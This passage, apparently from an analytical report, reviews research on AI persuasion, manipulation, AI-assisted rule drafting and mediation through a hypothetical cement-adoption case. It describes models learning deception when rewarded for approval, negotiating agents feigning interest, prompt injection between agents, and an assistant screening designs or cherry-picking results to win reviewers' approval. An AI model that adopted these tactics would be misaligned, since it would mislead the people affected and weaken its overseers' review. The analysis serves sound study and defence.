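Relying on readers to catch the errors is much less promising. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that it had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants felt they had learned as much from either. This makes the worry about tuned presentations more concrete. Engineers reading about cement should be better at spotting errors than members of the public reading about tax policy, but these experiments didn't test that.

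### Vaccines, supplements and savings

Studies of political persuasion may be a poor guide to whether people will accept a new product or treatment. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with official public health leaflets in a trial with 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. HPV is a virus that causes cervical and other cancers, and none of the parents knew their child to be vaccinated against it. Some parents talked to a GPT-4o chatbot for at least three minutes, others read the leaflets for the same time, and a control group saw nothing.

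The researchers gave the chatbot each parent's main reason for not vaccinating, an advantage over the leaflet, but the leaflet did at least as well. It raised parents' stated intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations over the control group, compared with 0.48 for a chatbot writing in its usual style and 0.33 for one limited to short conversational replies. After 45 days, only the leaflet still affected intentions, and its effect was modest. None of the three increased the number of parents who reported that their child had been vaccinated.

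More parents dropped out of the chatbot groups, so the comparison is imperfect. But it suggests that giving everyone the same good explanation can work as well as answering each person's objections. If that is also true for cement, the producer could get much of the benefit from a system fairly low on the scale of human modelling.

By contrast, *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* reports a trial in China in which a chatbot increased vaccinations and bookings. The trial ran from January to May 2024 with 2,671 parents of girls aged 12–15, and randomly assigned whole school classes to the chatbot or to usual care. Over two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the usual-care group. This is one extra vaccination or booking for about every 19 parents assigned to the chatbot.

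The two trials differ in ways that could explain the results. The Chinese parents had two weeks with the chatbot instead of a few minutes, and their comparison group received only usual care, which is easier to beat than a well-written leaflet shown to everyone. The Chinese chatbot group was also much more likely to consult a health professional about the vaccine (49.1% against 17.6%). Some of the effect may therefore have come from these consultations, and the chatbot's main contribution may have been to prompt them.

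Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation in nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a public policy, one of two investment funds, or one of two invented food supplements. In one version, the researchers told it to use manipulative techniques such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In the other, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. A comparison group read cards that favoured one option.

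On public policy, the version told to manipulate and the milder version both changed minds more often than the cards did. They didn't differ significantly from each other, so manipulation seems to have added little. On supplements, only the version told to manipulate was better than the cards at reversing people's preferences, and the milder version was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences people already held. An honest assistant might therefore be just as persuasive without manipulation when it argues about a policy, but less persuasive when it promotes a product.

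In the policy conversations, an AI judge found manipulative techniques in 30.3% of replies from the version told to use them and in 8.8% of replies from the version given no such instruction. The uninstructed version still had a hidden goal, which falls short of the openness that rational persuasion requires, so an assistant with a declared purpose might use them less. Monitoring for these techniques might miss some harmful influence, because their frequency did not reliably predict how many people changed their minds. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on nearly every measure.

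### What rewarding success does to honesty

None of this requires an assistant to learn from its own successes, but an organisation under pressure to get its product adopted would be tempted to train one that way. El and Zou (2025) tested the effects of such training in *Moloch's Bargain*, whose title alludes to a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander in which Moloch stands for competition that leaves everybody worse off.

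El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen and Llama, and three tasks: writing sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each item, the model wrote two competing messages, and another language model played 20 people who said what they thought and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts, which amounts to training a human model along with the persuader.

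El and Zou's headline figures pair a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. Each of these pairings combines results from different training runs. The run with the 6.3% sales gain had only 5.7% more misrepresentation. The headline social media figures all come from one run, in which engagement rose by 7.5%, disinformation by 188.6% and encouragement of harmful behaviour by 16.3%.

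The percentages also don't show how low the starting points were. The table gives the results of training with text feedback. "False content" means misrepresenting the product in the sales task and disinformation in the other two tasks.

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | False content before training | False content after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
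| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In a set of 1,024 items, the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is only about three extra misleading pitches, while the 188.6% rise in disinformation is an increase from about 17 false posts to 49. But Llama's posts became more accurate as they won more often, so rewarding a model for approval doesn't always make it less truthful.

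It did in most cases, though, even with instructions to stay truthful, because an invented detail could win a customer and no customer in the simulation could discover it and complain. The audience saw the messages but not the product description. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, a detail that wasn't in the description. Real buyers can return a watch case, but a builder can't return a slab and might not learn for years that a claim about its durability was false.

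The main weakness of the experiment is its simulated audience. El and Zou ran one check with people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. They did not repeat the check for elections or social media. The models were also much smaller than today's leading systems, which might more reliably follow an instruction to be honest. But the direction of the result matches what happened when Hackenburg and colleagues selected replies for their predicted effect on real participants. It also matches the earlier finding that training on human approval taught models to convince evaluators of wrong answers. An organisation that scores its assistant by signed orders should expect some loss of honesty, which is why defenders of a narrow role usually want to forbid that kind of reward.

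### Survey participants and regulators

Defenders of the assistant can draw considerable support from these experiments. If AI persuades mainly by supplying relevant information, people may come away better informed, and a builder who changes her mind after reading 12 accurate facts about setting times has not been wronged. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that this is possible but say it depends on accuracy, which varied widely between models, and on whether people can absorb so many claims at once. They also point out that much existing advocacy is selective or misleading, which can also be true of the salesmen the assistant competes with.

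The participants also differed greatly from regulators and firms. They were paid about £12 an hour, talked to strangers, and lost nothing by changing their minds. At most £1 was at stake in the donation experiment. A standards committee has test data, colleagues who disagree, lawyers, and objectors with their own evidence. AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points instead of 7.0), which suggests that expertise helps a little.

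Persuasion alone also would not end the deadlock over the cement, because even if an assistant shifted the insurer's opinion by 13 points, the insurer would still have no standard to rely on.

But some features of real adoption work would make the assistant more persuasive. It could contact the same people every week for a year, whereas most of the effects in these experiments came from a single conversation. Researchers don't yet know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The assistant could also write to every member of a committee and to the consultants they ask for a second opinion. Experts who consult each other are a much weaker check on the assistant if it has briefed all of them.

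Warning people in advance might help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which some participants saw a general warning before an AI tried to change their views. In one of the studies, another group was also told the AI's specific motives. The main result, given in the title, concerns political persuasion. Labelling a message as AI-generated is a weaker measure, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that researchers have not found that it makes the message less persuasive. The difference makes sense, since a builder can do more with a warning that the system is trying to sell the cement than with a label saying that a machine wrote the message.

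### Developers' thresholds for manipulation

Google tests its models for manipulation as a severe risk, and added it to its framework for dangerous capabilities in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets a threshold for a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough that one could reasonably expect severe additional harm. Google requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it widely releases a model that reaches this threshold.

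The company calls this threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. It recommends only moderate security against theft of such a model, because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society has ways to defend itself. Google DeepMind (2026) presented the experiments with 10,101 people as part of the same effort to measure the risk.

In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its equivalent document, the Preparedness Framework. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

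Neither approach fits the cement assistant well. Google's threshold concerns people who misuse a model to cause harm on a very large scale, and an assistant that falsely reassured a few hundred builders about one material would fall far below it. OpenAI's limit on lobbying comes closer, since an assistant that tries to win a committee's votes for a building-code amendment is arguably lobbying. But that limit wouldn't cover the letters to builders.

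## Drafting policy and brokering agreements with AI

Drafting a policy, such as the building-code amendment, depends less on predicting how particular people will react than persuading them to vote for it does, and it produces a text that opponents can read and attack. Brokering agreements varies more in how much the AI learns about the people involved. A very simple program can find a price that a buyer and a seller will both accept, while an AI mediator may learn things about each side that neither would tell the other.

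Governments already use AI to help draft laws, rules and licence applications. Most of the public evidence comes from interviews, official testimony and small trials in the United States, so it is much better for identifying the kinds of mistakes that occur than for estimating how often they occur.

### Gathering the evidence

For the cement, a drafter would start by finding out which tests suit the new ingredient, how similar materials have aged and what other countries require. An assistant can do this with very little knowledge of people, since it mainly has to understand what an official is asking for. The obvious risk is that it reports something false.

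The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had this problem with Elsa, an internal assistant it launched in June 2025. The agency said it was using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical trial plans. *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that staff disagreed about its accuracy. CNN then interviewed six current and former employees. According to Gizmodo, three described Elsa as helpful for jobs such as meeting notes and summaries, and three said it made up studies. The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents* adds that the agency's head of AI acknowledged the problem. Six interviews are too few to estimate an error rate, and these complaints are about a system from 2025.

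Reviewers can catch an invented study by looking it up, but a missing study is harder to notice because nothing in the draft points to it. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Jordan Ascher (2026), a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, explains that language models tend to give users the answers they want and, over a long conversation, may come to treat a user's assumptions as established facts. An official who asks which studies show that the cement survives frost may therefore get a list of real studies that omits the unfavourable ones. Ascher recommends that agencies tell the model to look for objections, and that reviewers see the prompts as well as the answers.

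### Writing the rule or the application

The writer of a rule has to foresee how people will read it and where they will look for loopholes. This takes general knowledge of people, but not a detailed model of any committee member. The most dangerous slant in a draft may be a single number. For example, one draft of the cement amendment might require cement to survive 50 cycles of freezing and thawing, and another 300. Both drafts would read equally well, but the 50-cycle requirement might allow a cement that crumbles in cold regions.

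In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. An employee who attended a demonstration recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80–90% of the work. Another employee recalled that the document it produced there looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the text that would enter the regulations. The department's general counsel wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said "We want good enough", according to meeting notes. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

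The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that both chambers of Congress have cleared chatbots for official work, and that staff use them to draft amendments and prepare questions for hearings. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* describes state lawmakers who use AI to get started on bills, and lobbyists who use it to follow hearings in several committees at once.

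The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In April 2025 it announced that AI would help write new laws and revise existing ones, and it set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to run the work (Akin Gump, *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws*, 2025). The government forecast that lawmaking would become up to 70% faster, while legal experts warned that AI may misread legal texts (Digital Watch, *AI to draft and amend UAE laws*). In a January 2026 white paper, the government put clarity ahead of speed and promised that people would stay in command (Pinsent Masons, *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*). Under that plan the system would also track each law's effects against chosen measures, and officials could use the results to adjust the law, so whoever chose the measures would have a lot of influence over later drafts.

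The most detailed evidence of actual errors comes from nuclear licensing. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) had a Microsoft tool write one chapter of a safety document for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor at Idaho National Laboratory. The tool retrieved passages from the design documents and gave them to GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

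Nuclear safety analysts who read the chapter found features that belong to other kinds of reactor, such as boric acid control. One reviewer objected to a power rating of 600 megawatts, because the facility can host reactors of at most 20 megawatts. The text also contained leftover instructions and fragments of conversation between the tool's AI agents. The analysts still estimated that starting from this draft would save about half the time needed to write the document by hand, though nobody timed the two methods.

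The team also compared three systems on one section of the chapter. The design documents limited leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second, but the Microsoft tool's draft gave 10,500. ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2) and Claude (running Sonnet 4.6) both gave the correct limit, although ChatGPT left out the reactor's protection system. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Microsoft tool averaged 2.5 over four measures of quality, ChatGPT 3.3 and Claude 5. Newer models seem to make fewer mistakes like the wrong leakage limit, but one section is a very small test.

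Even the best draft shows how hard checking can be. Sinha Roy and colleagues praise Claude's description of the protection system for its detail, but it describes "2-out-of-4" voting, which normally requires four channels, and then lists three. The source documents may contain the same mismatch, or the draft may have marked the voting rule as provisional. But a reviewer satisfied by the technical detail could easily miss the problem.

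In a separate test, a tool called Gordian turned a reactor's safety analysis into a 208-page draft for the commercial licensing process in one day, according to the Department of Energy (2026). A team of people typically needs four to six weeks. The department said an expert had checked the draft and found it rigorous, but its announcement gave no count of errors. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a critical study, describes the use of generative AI in licensing as one of several efforts to speed up nuclear approvals that could affect safety.

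Ordinary software can catch some drafting errors without an expert or another AI. It could compare every number in the cement application with the science-only AI's original output and stop at the first difference. This would have caught the wrong leak limit, but it could not check whether 50 freezing cycles was a sensible requirement, because that number comes from a judgement about risk.

### Answering comments

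Once an agency publishes a proposed rule, people can comment on it. Brookings points out that the agency wants technical information from these comments more than a count of supporters and opponents. Generative AI makes it more likely that some comments don't come from real people. To answer the genuine ones, an assistant has to find the worry behind each objection. That takes more understanding of people than drafting does, but less than persuasion, since a good answer can leave the writer opposed.

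US agencies already give AI part of this work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to analyse comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. Smith (2026) reported in *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI* that the Department of Transportation says AI helps it digest the tens of thousands of comments it receives on complex rules.

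A summary can mislead without containing anything false. An engineer might write that the cement will lose its surface after ten hard winters because salt reacts with the new ingredient. If the summary includes only that "some commenters raised durability concerns", the committee won't know about the mechanism and can't ask the science-only AI to test for it.

Ascher's rule is that agencies shouldn't use a model's output when checking it would take as much effort as doing the work, and he isn't sure that comment summaries pass. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose 20,000 comments arrive, 40 of them raise significant points, and the AI's summary omits four of those. An official who reads 500 comments at random has only about a 10% chance of coming across any of the four. For a 90% chance, the official would have to read a fraction *f* of the comments such that

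(1 − *f*)<sup>4</sup> = 0.1,

which gives *f* = 0.44, or about 8,750 comments.

Ascher suggests that an agency could run the model on comments from past rules and compare the results with its own earlier analysis, which would be a better check. It could also compare the new summary with comments that staff independently consider significant. If staff could recognise all 40 significant comments and checked 20 at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. In practice, they would probably recognise the submissions from trade associations and large laboratories but miss the one from an unknown engineer, who might be the only person to have noticed the salt.

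A slant introduced early is also harder to correct if one system does every step. The advocacy group Public Citizen describes SweetREX, a tool under development in August 2025 that could pick regulations to eliminate, draft the proposal, analyse the public comments and draft the final rule. The tool would summarise objections to its own draft, and the agency would decide how much humans oversee it.

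### Official review

Human reviewers are supposed to catch earlier mistakes, and lawyers in the US House of Representatives' Office of Legislative Counsel, who turn ideas into legal text, do catch errors in AI-written bills. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, which relays reporting by Politico, lists typical errors, such as confusing a tax credit with a deduction, citing the wrong statute, or defining "state" so narrowly that a federal programme excludes Washington DC. An adviser to the office said that fixing these drafts takes longer than writing them from scratch.

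The evidence that AI has overwhelmed the office is weaker than the headline suggests. Requests rose by 72% in the first 60 days of this Congress compared with the same period in the last one, but over 13 months the rise was only 5.7%. The office was still busy, with 78 attorneys and 23,239 requests in those 13 months, or about 300 requests per attorney. Politico found no bill written entirely by AI that had been put to a vote.

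These lawyers are experienced drafters who expect mistakes. Reviewers who have less time, or a reason to like the result, may accept what they are given. The clearest real case involves grants rather than draft rules. In 2025 two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of humanities grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum because the museum wanted to create an "inclusive" experience. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) recounts that DOGE used the chatbot's answers wholesale as the basis for ending more than 1,400 grants.

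In May 2026 a federal court ruled the terminations unconstitutional. It rejected the government's attempt to distance itself from ChatGPT's answers, because DOGE had chosen the tool and written the question. The case is strong evidence that officials will adopt AI output with hardly any checking when it serves what they already want to do, but weaker evidence about how a neutral reviewer would act. None of these accounts measures how often reviewers accept a faulty AI draft. The nearest experimental evidence is the finding that training a model on human approval made evaluators more likely to accept its wrong answers.

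The court could examine DOGE's question because it came out in litigation, but other prompts may be harder to recover. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that recent National Archives guidance exempts US agencies from record-keeping rules when staff use AI for "personal convenience". If agencies read that phrase broadly, someone reviewing a slanted draft could have no way to find out what staff had asked the AI for. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a wider concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

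Agencies may also automate the review. The Department of Energy plans a "reviewing agent" that would check AI-written documents against the nuclear regulator's guidance. The American Nuclear Society's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* adds that the department wants a tool for recording and resolving discrepancies. These tools would help find missing sections and inconsistent numbers. But if the drafting and reviewing systems learned from similar text, they may overlook the same problems, like the two panels with related mistakes in the earlier example.

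In reply to much of this, Ascher argues that senior officials have always relied on fallible juniors, and that agencies can manage AI in a similar way if they limit how much it writes to what staff can properly review. This seems right for the cement amendment, which might be two pages long, but it is much less convincing for a department that has lost staff and wants drafts in 30 days. ProPublica reports that the Department of Transportation had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees after January 2025, including more than 100 attorneys.

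### Finding terms that several parties accept

Even a perfect amendment wouldn't make the producer refit its kiln. Each party is waiting for another, so they need a way to act together. Suppose an assistant proposes this package. The standards body issues a provisional standard for paths and garden walls, where a crack is only a nuisance. The insurer covers only those uses. Builders order 20,000 tonnes and allow the standards body to monitor the results, and the producer refits one kiln. No promise is binding until all the parties have signed.

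An assistant could assemble this package from a written list of each party's conditions, without needing to change anyone's opinion of the cement or know much about the people involved. The work becomes more delicate when the parties hide their conditions, as they usually do over money.

Suppose the producer would accept as little as £110 a tonne, the builders would pay up to £130, and neither knows the other's limit. Any price in between leaves both better off, and on 20,000 tonnes the total gain is £400,000. A mediator who knows both limits could recommend £128, which gives the producer £360,000 of the gain and the builders £40,000. Both would probably agree. The mediator would not have to say anything false, and the builders couldn't discover how unequal the split was without learning the producer's limit.

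Software with no model of humans could set the price. Each side submits a sealed offer, and if the builders' offer is at least as high as the producer's, the program sets the price halfway between them. But the builders have a reason to offer less than the most they would pay, and the producer has a reason to ask for more than the least it would accept. Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed this procedure in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). In their standard example, the buyer's and seller's limits are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. When both sides adjust their offers in the usual way, a sale happens only if the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4.

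Half of all pairs could gain from trading, but only 9/32 of all pairs (28%) trade. The procedure still captures about 84% of the total possible benefit because the missed sales are the ones with the least to gain. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can do better in this example if both sides protect their secrets strategically, taking part is voluntary, and no outsider adds money.

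This result roughly measures how much a mediator's knowledge of people helps. If the parties are negotiating only a price, a program that knows nothing about either side can get most of the benefit. To do better, an AI mediator would have to infer the parties' limits from what they unintentionally reveal, or persuade them to disclose limits they would benefit from hiding. Real deals also involve terms such as test schedules, guarantees and the order in which people act, and a mediator that understands language can help more with those.

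*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes the best-known experiment on AI mediation. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote an opinion on a political question. In a system called the Habermas Machine, one language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose a winner. The participants then criticised the winning statement, and the system produced a revised version.

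The experiments involved 5,734 participants. People preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time, and rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. The human mediators were fellow participants, not professionals. Group members' views tended to move closer together after the process, and a virtual citizens' assembly that reflected the British population produced similar results.

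These results come from 2024, and current models would probably write better statements. The design is more interesting than the 56% figure. The second model predicted how much each participant would approve of a draft, and the system used it to choose among drafts, much as the predictor that Hackenburg and colleagues trained chose the most persuasive of 12 replies. The Habermas Machine was more benign because it worked from people's own opinions and they could criticise the result. But participants gave up nothing by agreeing on a statement. They didn't have to refit a kiln or insure a wall, so they had little reason to conceal their real positions.

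*Robots in the Middle* (2024), by Tan and colleagues, compared language models with people on 50 written scenarios that were closer to ordinary disputes. Raters judged the models' messages at least as good as the human ones in 84% of cases, and the models' choice of how to intervene at least as good in 62%. But the test measured whether the messages looked appropriate, not whether real parties reached a deal or kept to it.

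### Negotiating for one side and carrying out the deal

An assistant that works for the cement producer has a different aim from a mediator. It gains by discovering the builders' £130 limit and hiding the producer's own. This gives it a strong reason to model the builders closely and some reason to deceive them.

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis and colleagues reported early evidence of such deception in a small system. They trained AI agents to divide a set of objects through conversation, and some agents learned to feign interest in an object they didn't value so that they could later "concede" it. The agents found this tactic, which nobody had programmed, because the researchers trained them to get good deals.

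For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues held a competition in which people wrote instructions for language-model negotiators, then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the resulting agents. Encouragingly, warm agents did better across the main measures, though dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share. Some entrants used strategic concealment or prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into a message so that another AI follows them. An AI negotiating for a builder might reveal her limit to an opponent that used prompt injection.

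Carrying out a deal takes very little knowledge of people, but it does take authority over money and contracts. Once everyone has signed, an agent could place the orders, book the tests and release each payment when a result arrives. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers tested AI agents that bought and sold in a simulated market. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a seller gained 10 to 30 times more from responding quickly than from offering better quality. An agent with this bias might commit the builders to whichever cement producer answered first. A reviewer can correct a mistake in a draft, but once the agent has sent the money, somebody has to get it back. An agent that acts outside its authorised scope also does more harm when carrying out a deal than when drafting one.

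### Comparing the tasks with persuasion

The numbers below use Shah's 0-to-10 scale of human modelling. Like the earlier placements on that scale, they are rough guesses.

| Task for the cement | Human modelling needed | Who could notice a slant |
|---|---|---|
| Finding test results and foreign rules | 2 | Anyone who repeats the search |
| Drafting the amendment | 3 | Committee members, rival producers and lawyers |
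| Answering public comments | 5 | The people who commented, if they read the reply |
| Matching conditions that the parties have written down | 3 | All the parties |
| Mediating between parties with secret limits | 8 | Possibly nobody except the mediator |
| Negotiating for the producer | 9 | The builders, but only in part |
| Placing orders and releasing payments | 2 | Whoever checks the accounts, perhaps too late |
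| Choosing the message most likely to make a builder sign | 10 | The builder, if she recognises the tactic |

Drafting looks considerably safer than persuasion in this comparison. Rival producers have every reason to read an amendment closely, and they can quote a bad clause to the committee. Private letters to builders don't get that scrutiny. The advantage shrinks if the assistant also writes the amendment's explanation, since busy committee members may read only that.

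Mediation is much closer to persuasion than you would expect from its cooperative purpose. A builder may simply tell a mediator what would change their mind, which a persuader would have to guess. Payments are the exception to the scale because an agent that releases them can do serious harm while knowing almost nothing about people. Limits on human modelling wouldn't protect anyone from such an agent.

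The tasks also affect each other if the same assistant does them all. Suppose the standards body has publicly asked for three winters of results but tells the assistant in confidence that it would settle for one. If the assistant then drafts an amendment that requires one winter, the builders can inspect every word of the draft but cannot tell where the number came from.

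## How two separate systems can act as one

The one-winter requirement reached the draft because the same assistant mediated the dispute and then wrote the rule. Facts, targets and habits can also pass between the assistant and the science-only AI, even though they are separate programs. *Thoughts on Human Models* treats modelling people as a yes-or-no choice that developers should probably make early, since it seems worth doing either very well or not at all. Pairing the systems means one models people and the other doesn't. Whether this keeps the safety benefit of not modelling people depends on what passes between the two.

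### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

A bank box that needs two keys is closed to either keyholder alone but open to both together. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, states the same idea formally. To apply it to the cement, let *u* be the ability to invent a cement that passes its early tests but crumbles after ten winters. Let *v* be the ability to get a committee to accept it, and *f* a town full of crumbling foundations. Assume one rule, that anyone with both *u* and *v* can bring about *f*. The closure of a set of abilities, written cl, is everything that someone could reach from the set by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Then

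cl({*u*}) = {*u*}, cl({*v*}) = {*v*}, but cl({*u*, *v*}) = {*u*, *v*, *f*}.

An inspector who checks separately whether each system can reach *f* will correctly pass both. Inspecting either one more carefully wouldn't help, because neither has a fault.

Spera says that the mathematics is old and the example deliberately minimal. He works for a company and has a provisional patent on a way of checking for such combinations, so he has some interest in the problem seeming important. His count of real cases is more informative than the example. In 900 recorded tasks where AI systems used several tools, 42.6% included a step that needed two or more earlier results at once. Such steps are common, but the count doesn't measure how often they are dangerous.

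The proof shows only that a pair of safe systems *can* be unsafe. For a real pair to be unsafe, the rule about *u* and *v* must also be true, and it would be false in a town where an independent engineer tests every batch of cement for frost damage. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues similarly that AI safety is a property of the whole arrangement of machines, people and organisations, and that claims about one component mean little without a context of use. For the cement, that context consists largely of five channels.

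| Channel | What goes in | What comes out | Hazard that returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks | Wishes and complaints | Technical targets | The science-only AI learns about people |
| Presenting results | Recipes, predictions and tests | Letters, graphs and summaries | Reviewers approve bad designs |
| Feeding back verdicts | Acceptances and refusals | New targets, or a choice among designs | The search favours whatever people approve |
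| Calling the science-only AI as a tool | The assistant's requests | Designs that serve the assistant's plan | One planner can both invent and persuade |
| Training on outputs | Text or numbers from one system | Changes inside the other | Knowledge, habits or skills cross over |

### Writing the tasks

For example, builders complain that the cement is useless on cold mornings, and the assistant turns this into a requirement that the cement begin to set within four hours at 5°C. One requirement like this reveals almost nothing about anybody, but a few hundred reveal more. If the tasks always specify the cement's colour to a narrow tolerance and hardly ever mention road salt, a capable system could infer that whoever judges the results notices colour and forgets salt. Kumar and Garrabrant warn that abstract tasks leak more about people when somebody has tuned them to encode human problems,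 and an assistant that writes tasks all day does exactly this.

The format of the task limits how much information can leak. Suppose the assistant fills in 12 targets, each a three-digit number. Each target has 1,000 possible values, so one task can carry at most 12 × log<sub>2</sub>(1,000), or about 120 bits. A stricter form with five fields and eight options in each carries at most 15 bits. Over 200 tasks, the totals are 24,000 bits and 3,000 bits, roughly the size of 3,000 and 375 characters of plain text. If the science-only AI also keeps nothing from one task to the next, the stricter form limits it to 15 bits about its customers at any moment.

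A strict form makes the science-only AI less useful, because builders can't make every reasonable request through five menus. Kumar and Garrabrant's condition that only people, or systems without human models, write the tasks would close the channel more completely, but engineers would then have to do the translating, which is slow.

The leak is probably a smaller problem than letting the assistant write the targets, because whoever writes them also decides what the science-only AI works towards. If the assistant leaves out salt resistance, the science-only AI may do its job correctly and still return a cement that salt destroys. A fixed form helps with this too, because an engineer checking it can see an empty box marked "salt" much more easily than a missing sentence in two pages of instructions.

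### Presenting the results

When the results come back, the assistant writes them up for the builders, the insurer and the committee. The earlier audit calculation showed how much a write-up tuned for approval could weaken their review. An assistant can produce much of this effect by choosing which results to include, without writing anything false.

Suppose the new cement is on balance no better than ordinary cement, and the science-only AI compares the two on 20 properties. Each comparison is equally likely to favour either cement. The chance that at least five of the 20 favour the new one is 99.4%, so the assistant can almost always report five true, favourable results. A committee that thinks these five were the only comparisons will be impressed, since five out of five would happen by luck only about 3% of the time.

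Kumar and Garrabrant ask why a system should be expected to overfit to looking good, rather than to being good, when the two differ. They answer that people assess the results using their own judgement rather than an independent measure of what they want, so they accept bad designs that look good and send back good ones that look bad.

The committee could block the channel by agreeing on the list of 20 comparisons before anyone runs them and having the science-only AI's results go straight to committee members. The assistant could then explain the results but not choose them. This protects only reviewers who can read a table of freeze–thaw data. Some of the others will still rely on the assistant's explanation.

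### Selection outside a system and optimisation inside it

If the choice of what to try next depends on the committee's vote, the designs will gradually become better at winning votes, whether or not they make better cement.

In what Kumar and Garrabrant call "outer-loop" optimisation, people reject a design, developers rework the system, and the cycle repeats. People carry out every step of this search for approval, which spans many versions of the system. In the stronger "in-loop" kind, the system itself searches for designs that will be approved, using a model of its reviewers as it composes each one.

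Adding an assistant blurs the distinction. Suppose the assistant has learned to predict the committee's votes. The science-only AI generates many versions of a recipe, the assistant scores each one, and only the highest-scoring version goes to the committee. The developers can truthfully say that the science-only AI contains no model of people and that all the selection happens outside it, but the selection still happens inside the combined system, at computer speed.

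In the earlier example of repeated review, a bad recipe had a 10% chance of passing each time, and 38% of the approved recipes were good after up to five rounds. Now suppose that the assistant predicts the votes perfectly and screens 50 versions of each bad recipe, none of which cures its flaw. If the versions are independent, the chance that at least one would pass is

1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup> = 99.5%.

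Nearly every recipe then gets approved, and only 20% of the approved recipes are good, the same share as before review. A committee that met once a month would need more than four years to review 50 versions of one recipe. Real predictors make mistakes, but even if only half of the versions the assistant picks for bad recipes pass, about a third of the approved recipes are good, which is still worse than after five rounds of human review.

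Loops between two systems can also be hard to predict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) mentions a simple demonstration in which GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3 passed their outputs back and forth. Whether the outputs were stable depended on what the loop started with.

The best way to stop two systems from acting as one is to select designs by measurements that don't depend on anyone's opinion. For example, the load at which a concrete cylinder fails doesn't depend on how well someone presented the recipe. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that some methods built around human feedback might work with purely algorithmic feedback instead, and cement research already comes close to this. Som, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Active learning-based Bayesian optimization in the realm of copper slag-blended cement systems*, started with ten experiments and let an optimiser choose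 blends according to their two-day strength, cost and carbon dioxide emissions. *BOxCrete* (2026) describes a similar tool that predicts how the strength of a concrete mix develops over time.

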